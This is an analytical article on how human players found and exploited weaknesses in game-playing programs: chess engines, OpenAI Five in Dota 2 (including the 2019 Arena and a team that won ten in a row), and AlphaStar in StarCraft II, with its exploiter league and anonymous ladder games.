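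Kasparov later wrote that in playing anti-computer chess he was also playing "anti-Kasparov chess". He had given up his strengths, attack and deep opening preparation. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, both of his losses came in openings that he rarely played as Black. Vladimir Kramnik, who succeeded him as world champion, writes in a foreword to Müller and Schaeffer that Kasparov was still much the stronger player in 1997 and lost his nerve. Six games are too few to confirm that, but the record does show that playing to a machine's weaknesses could have drawbacks even for Kasparov.

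### The last matches

After Deep Blue, champions played programs that ran on ordinary computers. The table gives the scores of the main matches, with the human's points first.

| Year | Match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Levy – Chess 4.7 | 3½–1½ |
| 1989 | Levy – Deep Thought | 0–4 |
| 1996 | Kasparov – Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| 1997 | Kasparov – Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| 2002 | Kramnik – Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
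| 2003 | Kasparov – Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| 2003 | Kasparov – X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2006 | Kramnik – Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

In an eight-game match in Bahrain in October 2002, Kramnik took a 3–1 lead over Deep Fritz by winning the second and third games, in which he played conservatively for long-term advantages. He lost the next two games in tactical play. In the fifth, he lost a piece through a one-move blunder. In the sixth, still a point ahead, he sacrificed a piece for an attack, but the program defended accurately.

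Kasparov's four-game match with X3D Fritz in November 2003 followed a similar pattern. He lost the second game after a tactical oversight. In the third he locked the position with pawns, and the program moved its pieces back and forth while he prepared the winning advance. A leading program in 2003 therefore still had the weakness that Johansen had used in 1991. In *Beyond Deep Blue*, Newborn (2011) set out to show that Kasparov's difficulties of 1997 had recurred in the matches of 2002, 2003 and 2006, but concluded that the programs' steady improvement was more important.

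The best-known late example is a 2008 game on the Internet Chess Club between Hikaru Nakamura and Rybka, then the leading engine. Each side had three minutes for the whole game. Nakamura blocked the position and gave up material, so that Rybka evaluated itself as ahead. In chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Rybka avoided that draw by opening the position, and lost. The short time limit reduced the depth of Rybka's search, and this was a single game, so the result is weak evidence of how Nakamura would have done in a match.

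### Telling exploits from good chess

Most of these wins came from players who were at least as strong as the program, so many of them may be ordinary good chess in positions that suited the human. Bent Larsen's 1993 match in Copenhagen shows how hard it is to tell such wins from ones that exploited a program's weakness. Larsen, the leading Danish grandmaster, beat a prototype of Deep Blue 2½–1½. In the first game he exchanged all its knights and left it with two bishops, which need open lines, in a position that had few. Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Blue team said this should not have worked, and would not have if someone had told the machine to exchange pawns and open lines. That describes a specific gap in the program's evaluation, but Larsen was also an excellent player. After the team made adjustments, the remaining three games were drawn.

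Bronstein's results at Aegon are better evidence of exploitation. A player would normally need to be rated about 545 points above his opponents to score 11½ out of 12. Bronstein was rated 2405 in 1993, so without a special advantage he would have needed opponents rated around 1860 on average. Aegon's programs were almost certainly stronger than that, since as a group they outscored the humans that year, and Hitech had beaten Bronstein in 1990. The sample is small, but luck and general strength together seem unlikely to fully explain his results.

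Even so, few players below master strength could use these methods against the strongest programs, because they had to reach a suitable closed position, stay out of tactical trouble for dozens of moves and then win the game. Friedel's trick with the trapped knight came close to something any amateur could learn and repeat, but it worked against a home computer on a low setting.

### How the programs outgrew the method

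Deeper search removed the simplest weaknesses. In another 1983 position that Friedel describes, many programs gave up four pawns trying in vain to save a rook, and so drew a won game. A modern engine wins from the same position with a thousandth of a second per move. Berliner was right that no search to a fixed depth catches every threat, but programmers made searches follow suspicious lines further than others. It is also hard for a person to set up a trick that needs more than ten moves to work.

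Better evaluation also mattered, because a program can avoid a long-term problem without searching far enough to see it if its evaluation formula accounts for the early signs. While preparing for his 2002 match, Kramnik used Fritz on a laptop to go through Deep Blue's 1997 games. In positions that required deep calculation, Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten, and in positions that required judgement, its move was usually slightly better. Deep Blue had needed special chips, so much of the progress since 1997 must have come from better software.

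Kramnik lost the 2006 match 4–2, and he says humans had no chance after about 2010. Neural networks cannot have been the cause, because AlphaZero's results only appeared in 2017, but they later replaced the hand-written formulas whose gaps players such as Larsen had used. Greater strength removed most of the weaknesses in chess programs, but in Go it did not remove the one that Pelrine used against KataGo.

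The conditions also favoured the developers. Before matches they had test games, other programs and a few hired masters, and they already knew about the slow positional weaknesses. The attackers were mostly masters and grandmasters at arranged events, where they played one to eight games against each opponent. Owners of commercial programs could practise at home for as long as they liked, but Kasparov could not practise against the 1997 Deep Blue. Players could often try again, as Bronstein did in eight Aegon tournaments, but usually against a newer version. The programs generally did not learn during a match, but their developers could change them between events, so a method that worked one year might fail the next. In Copenhagen, developers made changes between games.

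Some weaknesses remain in composed positions. *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* (Friedel, 2020) discusses a 1951 study by J. Hasek in which White can hold a draw with one precise strategy. A reader had Rybka analyse it for 36 hours, but the program did not find the answer, and Friedel still considered the study a real challenge for engines more than ten years later. An engine may keep playing for a win in such a position when none is possible. To use this weakness in a game, however, a defender must first reach such a position from the start against an engine that outplays everyone.

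People who want an even contest against an engine today mostly play at odds, where the engine starts without one of its pieces. The free neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero has versions trained to play this way, and the public can play them on the website Lichess. A person with an extra knight has good reason to exchange pieces and avoid complications, much as Levy did. But that approach makes sense against any opponent who starts a knight down, so a win at odds is not evidence of a weakness in the engine.

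## Dota 2: OpenAI Five opened to the public

Most of the people who beat chess programs were masters playing at arranged events. OpenAI let many more people try to beat its Dota 2 programs. In 2017, visitors to a tournament played its one-against-one bot, and in April 2019 anyone who registered could play OpenAI Five. Both times, some players found strategies that beat the program.

### The one-against-one bot

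In one-against-one Dota 2, two heroes fight along one of the map's three paths, or lanes. Small computer-controlled units called creeps march down the lane from both ends, and towers guard it. A player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or by destroying a tower.

OpenAI's bot learned this game mainly by playing itself. In August 2017, during The International, the game's annual world championship, it beat several professionals. OpenAI lists wins of 3–0 over Blitz, 2–1 over Pajkatt and 3–0 over CC&C on a single day. All three thought that Sumail would work out how to beat it. Sumail lost 6–0 to the newest version but won two of three games against the version from the day before. A day later the bot beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0.

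OpenAI also set up the bot for visitors to the tournament, who played more than 1,000 games and could try to win by any means. Three kinds of strategy worked. Creep pulling needed the least skill. A player approached each new wave of the bot's creeps just as it appeared, so that the creeps gave chase. Eventually dozens of creeps were following the player around the map, and the bot's tower gradually wore down. Other players bought two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made them much faster than the bot at the start. They used the extra speed to get an early kill, then built on that lead to get a second kill. A few killed the bot in the opening moments by quickly landing three to five hits with a spell called raze.

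The raze attack is hard to call an exploit. OpenAI says it required a lot of skill, and the people who managed it had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, at a time when 99.99% of players were below 7,500. Creep pulling is much more clearly an exploit, because it involved hardly any of the abilities that make someone good at Dota 2. Another player tried to distract the bot with his courier, a unit that carries items, but failed.

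OpenAI expected to fix these problems the way it had fixed the bot's weakness to Pajkatt's early magic wand, by adding the new situation to the training games. Adding a particular purchase fixes a weakness that the developers already know about. More random variation in training, which had ended one tester's run of wins, was a broader remedy because it can also fix weaknesses that nobody has found, provided it happens to produce the right situations. Changing a hero's speed at random might prepare a bot for an opponent with speed items, but it is very unlikely to produce an opponent who leads a crowd of creeps around the map.

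OpenAI did not think it could fix such problems one at a time in the five-against-five game, because there would be too many. The program would have to handle situations that had not come up in training.

### OpenAI Five's record against strong teams

The developers of OpenAI Five kept the random variation from the earlier bot and added more. They varied the items heroes carried so that the program would meet opponents with unusual equipment. According to Berner and colleagues, the program's five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight anyone who came near, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. To discourage this, the developers began to assign heroes to lanes at random and penalise them for leaving, although a later experiment suggested that this made little difference.

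The program's matches were limited to 17 heroes and excluded some items that let a player control several units at once. Seventeen heroes can form 6,188 teams of five, compared with about 168 million for the full 117. Before the match against OG, the developers spent several weeks training the program with up to 25 heroes. With the added heroes, it reached roughly the 95th percentile of players, but it was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time for the match.

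The table shows OpenAI Five's games against strong human teams from August 2018 on, as Berner and colleagues list them. An L marks a loss.

| Date | Opponent | Won by OpenAI Five | Length of games (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 of 3 | 22, 25, 36 L |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 of 3 | 17, 49 L, 39 L |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and Chinese Legends | 0 of 2 | 52 L, 46 L |
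| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 of 3 | 49, 48, 32 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 of 4 | 24, 25, 28, 26 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 of 3 | 17, 32, 28 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 of 2 | 38, 21 |

OpenAI Five lost the third game on 5 August because the audience chose its heroes and deliberately picked a bad combination. Normally, teams take turns choosing heroes before a game. OpenAI (2018) reports that the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began.

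The other four losses that month came in normal matches. All three of the program's wins took 25 minutes or less, and every loss took more than 35. Berner and colleagues describe the same pattern in the program's early play. It pushed for large fights from the start and often won quickly. If the other team avoided those fights, OpenAI Five fell behind and could not recover.

OpenAI attributed the later improvement mainly to longer training, with eight times as much computing in total. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the program was still weak in long games. In a Reddit thread about the OG match, gwern, who writes about AI, asked whether OpenAI Five had learned to play from behind or had just become so strong early in games that nobody could get ahead of it. The two games of almost 50 minutes against Team Lithium show that by October it could at least win long games, but not how it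 would do against a team that planned to avoid fights throughout.

### What an unbeaten run can establish

OpenAI announced at the OG match that OpenAI Five had also won three private series 2–0, which made eight wins in eight games. The later list shows that each private series continued after the second game, and that OpenAI Five won all twelve games.

Suppose the program had a fixed chance q of losing any game against a professional team. Its chance of winning eight in a row would be (1 − q)⁸. This equals 5% when

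q = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

A program that lost 31% of its games would still have a one-in-twenty chance of an 8–0 record, so at the usual 95% confidence level, eight wins rule out only loss rates above about 31%. Twelve wins lower that limit to 22%. Even these limits are generous to the program, because they treat every game as played by the same version, and OpenAI kept training it between matches. The earlier wins are still relevant, since later versions were stronger, but only OG played the April 2019 version, and two wins are compatible with a loss rate as high as 78%.

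The calculation also assumes that the chance of losing stays the same from one game to the next. That is unlikely if the human team can practise against a program that doesn't change. After the match, an interviewer asked Johan "N0tail" Sundstein of OG whether his team could win a game against OpenAI Five if they played five more. In the answer Irpan quotes, Sundstein was sure they would win at least one, thought they would win more often over ten games, and believed that with 50 games they would start winning "very very reliably". He later said that the program had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, meaning what each team can see of the map.

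N0tail had just lost 2–0, so his forecast is weak evidence, but OG did have a specific plan. The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* quotes him saying that his team needed to split the bots up and exploit their flaws. OG led the first game by 19 kills to 16 after 18 minutes but went on to lose. Professional teams also had little reason to prepare. A commenter in gwern's thread pointed out that they earned their living from the full game and would have had to learn the 17-hero version separately, for no prize money.

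### The Arena

OpenAI never gave OG 50 games, but it did let the public play. OpenAI (2019) announced an event called the Arena to find out how far people could exploit OpenAI Five or otherwise reliably beat it. The company already knew that clever strategies worked against its one-on-one bot, but said it did not know whether they would work against OpenAI Five.

Before the Arena opened, Irpan fully expected someone to find a simple exploit, as visitors had in 2017, and thought the number of players would matter more than their skill. Gwern, also writing before the opening, proposed a test: if Dota 2 players around the world worked together and still found no such exploit, OpenAI Five was very good.

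By then OpenAI had tested the program in the matches listed in the table, against its pool of 83 reference agents, and with its own test teams. But the only professionals who had faced the April version had played it twice.

The Arena opened at 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday 18 April 2019 and closed 78 hours later, at midnight on Sunday. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that 15,019 people played against OpenAI Five. Others played alongside it in a cooperative mode. Teams could play more than once and learn from one another. According to ONE Esports, players discussed the program's weaknesses in Reddit threads and on dedicated Discord servers.

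WIN.gg reports that OpenAI had switched off learning during the Arena, so every team faced the same version of OpenAI Five and could repeat whatever had worked. This made exploits much easier to find than in a professional match. Berner and colleagues date the end of the training run to 22 April, the day after the Arena closed, so OpenAI may have continued training a separate copy while the Arena was open.

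### Counting the losses

OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 games to 29 of those teams. OpenAI published the resulting win rate of 99.4%. GamesBeat's headline, *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, wrongly describes this figure as the share of players defeated.

The 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. People often left when they were losing, and some left as soon as both sides had chosen their heroes. OpenAI Five never quit, so OpenAI counted all of these games as wins. The loss rate depends on whether they belong in the total:

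| Measure | Count | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses, all games | 42 | 7,257 | 0.58% |
| Losses, completed games only | 42 | 4,117 | 1.0% |
| Teams that won at least once | 29 | 3,193 | 0.9% |

Neither loss rate is quite right. The 0.58% figure includes games that stopped before they had properly begun and a few that ended for technical or personal reasons. The 1.0% figure leaves out many games that the humans were about to lose. By either figure, OpenAI Five was clearly very hard for the usual mix of opponents to beat.

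An average hides large differences between teams, however. One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. If every team had a 0.58% chance of winning each game, the chance of winning ten particular games in a row would be

0.0058¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²³.

Such a run could have started at no more than 7,257 games, so the chance that any team would manage one is still less than one in a million billion. With the 1.0% figure, the chance is larger but still negligible. Even a team that won half its games would win a given set of ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. A team would need to win about 93% of its games to have an even chance of winning all ten.

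So this team must have had a far better chance of winning than the others, and it probably won most of its games once it had settled on its strategy. This one team matters more for exploitability than the thousands that lost. If its win rate was 93%, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.43 out of a maximum of 0.5. The true figure is uncertain because the estimate comes from only ten games, which were the best run of any team in the Arena.

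The remaining 32 losses were spread over 28 teams, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. A single win isn't enough to tell whether a team had found a weakness it could use again. Some teams may have had a good strategy and stopped playing, while others may have played well or been lucky.

Few teams played enough games to settle the matter. Teams played 2.3 games on average, far fewer than the 50 that N0tail had in mind. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win had a combined win rate of 24%, which would mean they played about 175 games between them, or six each. This fits the idea that persistence helped, but a team that plays more games also has more chances to win one by luck.

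There is weak evidence that players improved during the event. OpenAI Five first lost after 459 games, just over six hours in, and WIN.gg reports that only three teams had won after 1,000 games. If each of those three had won once, the loss rate was 0.3% in the first 1,000 games and 0.6% in the remaining games. But with only 42 losses in total, chance alone would produce so few losses in the first 1,000 games about 15% of the time.

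### How the ten-win team played

ONE Esports describes the winning team's method as split-pushing. To win, a team must destroy the enemy's Ancient, a structure protected by other buildings. Teams often gather all five heroes to fight the enemy and then attack buildings together. A team that split-pushes avoids these fights and sends heroes to attack whichever lane the enemy has left undefended. When the enemy comes to defend it, the heroes leave and attack elsewhere.

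The team combined this with several other tactics. They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before the creeps could reach the human base. Buildings take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, a rule known as backdoor protection, so OpenAI Five's heroes could not break into the base even when they reached it. The team also used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to attack a building and get away, and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its Ancient, so the players could destroy it quickly once the way was clear.

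Each part of this plan exploited a weakness in OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues report that even the final version relied heavily on large group battles. That strength is much less useful against a team that refuses to fight. Self-play probably gave the program little practice against such opponents, because it trained against copies of itself that also favored fighting. The developers had already seen it fall behind in 2018 against teams that avoided early fights.

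OpenAI staff answered questions on Reddit during the Arena. One player had noticed that in the games humans won, OpenAI Five reacted to what it could see but did not seem to predict where a split-pushing hero would go next. A team member replied that the program had learned to counter the strategies that came up in its own training. That would explain why so few teams beat it and why a strategy from outside its training could work so well.

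Invisibility was a similar gap. OpenAI had excluded it from the program's matches in June 2018, and during the Arena Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, named it as something the program could still learn. He was less hopeful about the hand-written parts of the program, such as the rules for buying items. He called these parts "a clear weakness" and wrote that more training would not improve them. Other gaps came from limits on what the program could observe. For example, it did not receive the location of some spells that cover an area of ground, so its heroes walked into the area and left only after taking damage.

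The restricted hero pool may have hidden part of the problem. Before the Arena, a commenter in gwern's thread wrote that split-pushing was the usual answer to a team that attacks as a group, but that the heroes best suited to it were not among the 17. If so, the ten-win team succeeded without the best heroes for its strategy. OpenAI Five might have learned to deal with those heroes if it had trained against them, but nobody tested this.

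### Two readings of the results

Chollet and Brockman drew nearly opposite conclusions from the Arena. Chollet, arguing that skill at a game is not evidence of generality, called OpenAI Five "very brittle" because non-champion players had found ways within days to beat it reliably. He cited OpenAI's own results page for this. Brockman told GamesBeat that the community had worked together to catalogue every weakness, and that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect bots with human-written rules.

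Chollet is right about the time, as all 42 losses happened within 78 hours. He is also right that the winners weren't champions, but they were far from average. The first to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, in a 45-minute game that led to some accusations of cheating. GamesBeat puts the average rating of the 115 winning players at 6,500. In OpenAI's 2018 figures, a rating of 5,500 was at the 99th percentile, so the typical winner was among the best 1% of players.

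The word "reliably" fits the ten-win team and perhaps two or three others. Most of the winners won only once, so there is no evidence of whether they could win reliably. The results support a narrower version of Chollet's claim, that a team that was not the world champion found a strategy that beat OpenAI Five repeatedly. They don't show that many ordinary players had learned to beat the program at will, as his wording could suggest.

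The win rate also supports Brockman's view that the exploits were hard to use. Thousands of people were playing a fixed opponent and sharing advice. If a trick as simple as creep pulling had existed, many teams would probably have copied it, and OpenAI Five's losses would have risen sharply. Instead, it won 99% of completed games. Split-pushing took five coordinated players who could avoid fights for most of a game, which few teams could manage. However, a strategy discovered on the last evening would have had little time to spread.

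Brockman went further and said the result gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems "robust and hard to subvert". The Arena only weakly supports this, because the average team tried two or three times and the players had no copy of the program to train an attacker against. The result shows that OpenAI Five had at least one serious weakness, but none obvious enough for large numbers of people to find and use in four days.

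Brockman was mostly talking about how easily an ordinary opponent could beat the program, while Chollet was talking about whether a determined one could. The program came close to passing gwern's test, since the community found no easy trick for beating it but did find a demanding strategy that worked.

The ten-win run also looks more like the result of exploiting OpenAI Five's weaknesses than of greater all-round strength. OG and three other professional teams had lost all twelve of their games, though most were against earlier versions. If the ten-win team was weaker than OG, the results form a cycle in which it beat OpenAI Five, OpenAI Five beat OG, and OG would have beaten it. This cycle is likely but unconfirmed, because the two teams never played each other.

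### The end of the search

OpenAI had announced before the Arena that it was retiring OpenAI Five from competition. During the question session, several players asked the company to keep it available. The team answered that every update to Dota 2 changed the game, so the program would need more training each time. It could have run on an old version of the game, but that would have taken maintenance, and players would have had to switch versions to play against it. The team also saw little more to gain from competition after the win over OG and wanted to use Dota 2 for other research.

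This left the Arena's most important results without a follow-up. Nobody could check how many other teams would have learned the ten-win team's strategy in another week, whether easier strategies existed, or how OG would have done over 50 games.

It also remained unclear whether OpenAI could have fixed the weakness. The developers already had some of the methods they would have needed. To teach the program to attack Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, they had made Roshan easier to kill in some training games, and a team member said they had tried several such ways of making other skills easier to learn. Similar training might have taught the program to handle invisibility or split-pushing. The developers would also have had to replace the hand-written rules, and they had promising early results with a version that learned which items to buy.

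OpenAI trained a stronger agent after the Arena but tested it against OpenAI Five, which did not play like the ten-win team, so the result does not settle the question. An agent could win nearly all of its games against OpenAI Five and still lose to a team that avoided its heroes and attacked its buildings.

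## StarCraft II: AlphaStar playing anonymously on the public ladder

In the summer of 2019, DeepMind entered AlphaStar in ordinary ranked games of StarCraft II under anonymous accounts, so opponents did not know when they were playing a machine. In the Arena, by contrast, players knew they were facing OpenAI Five and could try to beat it as often as they liked. The anonymous games gave a good estimate of AlphaStar's strength against human players, but they gave those players almost no chance to look for exploits. The clearest exploit came from a single game six months earlier.

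### Ten wins and a loss

StarCraft II has three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, each with its own units and buildings, and professionals usually specialise in one. AlphaStar beat the professional TLO 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and his teammate MaNa 5–0 a week later. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. This suited MaNa, who was among the ten strongest Protoss players, but TLO was a Zerg specialist. According to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019), he had prepared by playing about 100 games as Protoss.

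The program also had the physical advantages of seeing everything within sight of its units at once, without moving a camera, and giving orders very fast. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) measured each player's peak actions per minute in short bursts of fighting. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Professionals playing each other mostly peaked at 200 to 350 during fights, and Korzekwa found no clear case above 450. DeepMind credited the wins to better decisions, but Korzekwa concluded that the speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the games. A program that controls its units this well can win fights despite a poor plan, so the ten wins may have hidden strategic weaknesses.

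On 24 January 2019, DeepMind announced these results, and MaNa played a new version live. This one had to move a camera, as people do. It had trained for only seven days, but DeepMind's internal tests put its rating above 7,000, almost level with a version that needed no camera. (The scale is that of Blizzard, the game's publisher, and works much like Elo.)

AlphaStar built a large army, mostly of Stalkers, a mobile ground unit, and set out to attack. MaNa then flew a couple of units into its base in a transport, the warp prism, and AlphaStar marched its whole army home. The Escapist judged that these units could do some damage but were no serious threat, and that AlphaStar could have ignored them and kept attacking. MaNa kept luring the army back, and Synced describes AlphaStar repeatedly making the same mistake. Meanwhile, he built Immortals, which are very effective against Stalkers. A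 community news report, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), credits his win to the Immortals and to careful scouting.

AlphaStar's network did not change during a game. It kept a memory of the game so far, but could use that memory only in ways it had learned in training. A person who has marched an army home twice for nothing will probably work out what the opponent is doing. AlphaStar could respond differently the third time only if training had already prepared it for such an opponent. Korzekwa points out that the agents learned to handle only the tactics that other agents used, and that nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether any of them had tried this kind of harassment. A reader commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* complained that a single Phoenix, a flying fighter, could have destroyed the transport, but AlphaStar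 followed it with three Oracles, which cannot shoot at flying units.

The loss could have come from trouble with the camera, too little training, or a flaw that the December agents also had. Korzekwa mainly blames the camera and the short training. This version seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map, and agents with a similar amount of training had lost 94% of their games against the ones that beat MaNa. But DeepMind trained the camera version against a league that was already strong, which may be how it reached such a high rating in a week. The rating did not reveal a weakness that a professional found and exploited within one game.

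### How the league trained

By the summer, DeepMind had reorganised the league in which AlphaStar's agents trained. The league now included two types of exploiter, agents that searched for weaknesses in other agents.

Vinyals and colleagues first trained networks to imitate people by predicting what they did in 971,000 recorded games. Without further training, these networks ranked above 84% of human players. Every agent in the league started as a copy of one of these networks and received a penalty in later training when its choices moved away from the original's. This kept human strategies in use. An agent that is good with ground units will do worse at first if it tries flying units, so trial and error alone would rarely discover strategies that depend on flying units.

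DeepMind intended to test three main agents, one for each race, against human players. These agents played 35% of their training games against current versions of themselves and each other, and 50% against saved copies of agents from throughout the league. The remaining 15% were against exploiters from earlier in training and old main agents they could no longer beat.

The saved copies were there to keep the main agents from forgetting how to beat old strategies. The league chose among the copies according to how much trouble they caused. If a main agent beat a copy with probability x, the league picked that copy with a probability proportional to

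(1 − x)^p,

where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Take p = 2 and three copies that the main agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. They would make up about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. If an old strategy started to win again, the main agent would meet it more often until it had relearned the answer. With an equal chance for every copy, a rare but devastating strategy would affect so few games that the agent could do well on average while always losing to it.

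Main exploiters played only against the main agents. An exploiter that was losing more than 80% of its games spent half its time playing older, easier versions of those agents, so that it had something to learn from. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, the league saved a copy for the main agents to train against. The exploiter then restarted from the imitation network, which made it more likely to find a different weakness.

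League exploiters played against saved copies of every type and looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle. They had a 25% chance of starting again each time the league saved a copy. Neither type of exploiter had to be good all round, because no main exploiter looked for its flaws. The league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, and it produced almost 900 saved players in 44 days.

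### How much the exploiters helped

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect in a smaller experiment, with one map and only Protoss agents.

| League | Rating of the main agent | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column measures how hard a whole league is to exploit. It shows the first group of agents' expected score against a second group when each group uses the mixture of its members that does best against the other. The rating gain of 284 points is more modest. Under the researchers' rating model for their league, it means winning roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of games against the agent that trained without exploiters.

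These ratings came from games against a set of test agents that included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, which may have favoured the agents that had trained with exploiters. The set also included 17 agents that DeepMind had kept out of training, each of which followed a chosen human strategy, such as attacking early with flying units. In the full run, the main agents beat a growing share of those 17.

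Another comparison from the same experiment shows that a rating can hide forgetting. An agent trained only by self-play reached a rating of 1,519, while one that also played old copies of itself reached 1,540. But the self-play agent's win rate against whichever past version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

During the full run, the main exploiters became less successful. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were getting harder to exploit. It could also mean that the exploiters were reset before they had time to find the remaining weaknesses. Because exploiters began with human strategies and were penalized for leaving them, they probably searched for weaknesses close to normal human play. That made sense for a program that would face people, but it offered less protection against very strange strategies. Vinyals and colleagues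 do not report training a new attacker against the finished agents.

The league produced the variety its designers wanted. The Protoss agents formed about 3,000,000 non-transitive cycles of three that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents.

### The ladder test

In July 2019, Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* invited players on the European server to opt in to games against AlphaStar. They would not know which games were against it, and a loss would lower their rating as usual. DeepMind wanted opponents to play their "usual mix of strategies". AlphaStar would not learn from the games. It could now play all three races, but it had to view the map through a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds.

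DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages of training. For each race, the imitation network played 30 games, a version with 27 days of league training played 60, and the final version played 30, for a total of 360 games across the three races.

Players identified AlphaStar's accounts during the second stage. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that some of them noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Replays from these accounts showed actions that a person would find extremely difficult. AlphaStar also never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts people use to select sets of units, and Korzekwa knew of nobody at a high level who plays without them. DeepMind stopped the second stage while AlphaStar's ratings were still rising. It then spread the final version's games over several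 accounts and switched between them regularly.

| Race | Games won by the final version | Rating | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were at the level of Grandmaster, the top league, and on average AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of the server's roughly 90,000 ranked players.

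Thirty games is a small sample for a rating. In Blizzard's model, the chance of beating an opponent rated d points lower is Φ(d/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a player who wins 60% of 30 games against similar opponents, the standard error of the rating is about

568 × √(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.386 × √30) ≈ 130 points,

where 0.386 is the height of the normal curve at the point where Φ equals 0.6. The true rating could therefore easily be 260 points higher or lower. But even 260 points lower, the Zerg agent would still have been above about 99.5% of players, so the main result is safe.

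However, AlphaStar was not superhuman under these conditions. TLO's rating on the same server software averaged 6,336, slightly above AlphaStar's best. A top professional could beat it by playing better, so the final version's 29 losses in 90 games are not in themselves evidence of exploits.

### What anonymity removed

People often change how they play when they know the opponent is a machine. Some chess players chose odd openings against computers and got worse positions. If AlphaStar had played under its own name, some opponents would have lost games to failed experiments and others would have copied each other's tricks. Its rating would have depended on how these effects balanced out. David Silver, who co-led the project, told Scientific American that the team wanted to learn "how well does this pool of humans perform against us?", and a blind test is a good way to find out.

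The same anonymity made exploits very hard to find. Players had no reason to look for a program's weaknesses in an opponent they took for a person, and anyone who found an exploit by accident could not arrange a rematch to try it again.

AlphaStar's final version played 90 games, probably too few to face a winning style that only one opponent in 1,000 used. Even if it had faced one, the game would have looked like any other loss. In the Arena, one team's strategy stood out because the team could use it ten times in a row.

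The live game and the ladder test differed on all the points that matter for finding exploits, apart from learning:

| | Live game, January 2019 | Ladder test, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier testing | League games, and ten wins by other versions over TLO and MaNa | League games, 17 held-out strategies, and advice from professionals on fair limits |
| Possible attackers | MaNa, who had lost five games to earlier versions | European players who had opted in |
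| Opportunity | One game | 360 games, 90 of them against the final version |
| Repeat attempts | Within the game | Only by chance |
| Learning during play | None | None, but DeepMind brought in later versions |

MaNa had far less time against AlphaStar than the ladder players combined, but he knew he was playing AlphaStar and could repeat a trick as soon as it worked. On the ladder, DeepMind played only anonymous games. A developer could get the benefits of both designs by playing anonymous games first, then revealing the account and leaving the same version online.

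### Weaknesses in the ladder games

Some players later recognised AlphaStar as their opponent and shared their replays. Korzekwa describes a game that Lowko, a Dutch streamer, won against an opponent he later identified as AlphaStar. In other replays, the program trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a well-placed enemy unit, and kept using tactics that were failing. Korzekwa compares these errors to the one MaNa exploited. The players were guessing who their opponent was, but the lack of control groups was a strong clue.

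DeepMind later published the replays of all AlphaStar's ladder games. MaNa approved of the new limits on the program's speed and view, but DeepMind quotes him as saying he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses", which he did not list.

David Churchill, a computer scientist who runs an annual StarCraft tournament for programs, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*, he added that it needed training on every new map, whereas people adapt much faster. He had reviewed the Nature paper, but he gave no test results. The ladder games could not test his point about maps because Blizzard had changed its selection a few weeks earlier, and AlphaStar played only on the four of the seven maps that it already knew.

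Forum users were harsher. In a thread on Blizzard's site, *AlphaStar paper is out*, one user described a replay in which the professional Reynor built bunkers, small fortifications, as an early attack. The program reportedly did nothing about them and then expanded to the wrong place. In another post in the thread, a user complained that AlphaStar had played too few games for opponents to study it. In a discussion on the StarCraft site TL.net that included youngjiddle (2019), a poster claimed that the program would repeatedly walk into the same trap. These opinions are consistent with MaNa's game. But the posters were judging from replays, and people tend to pick out games in which a program looks foolish, so their examples don't show how often such weaknesses would make it lose.

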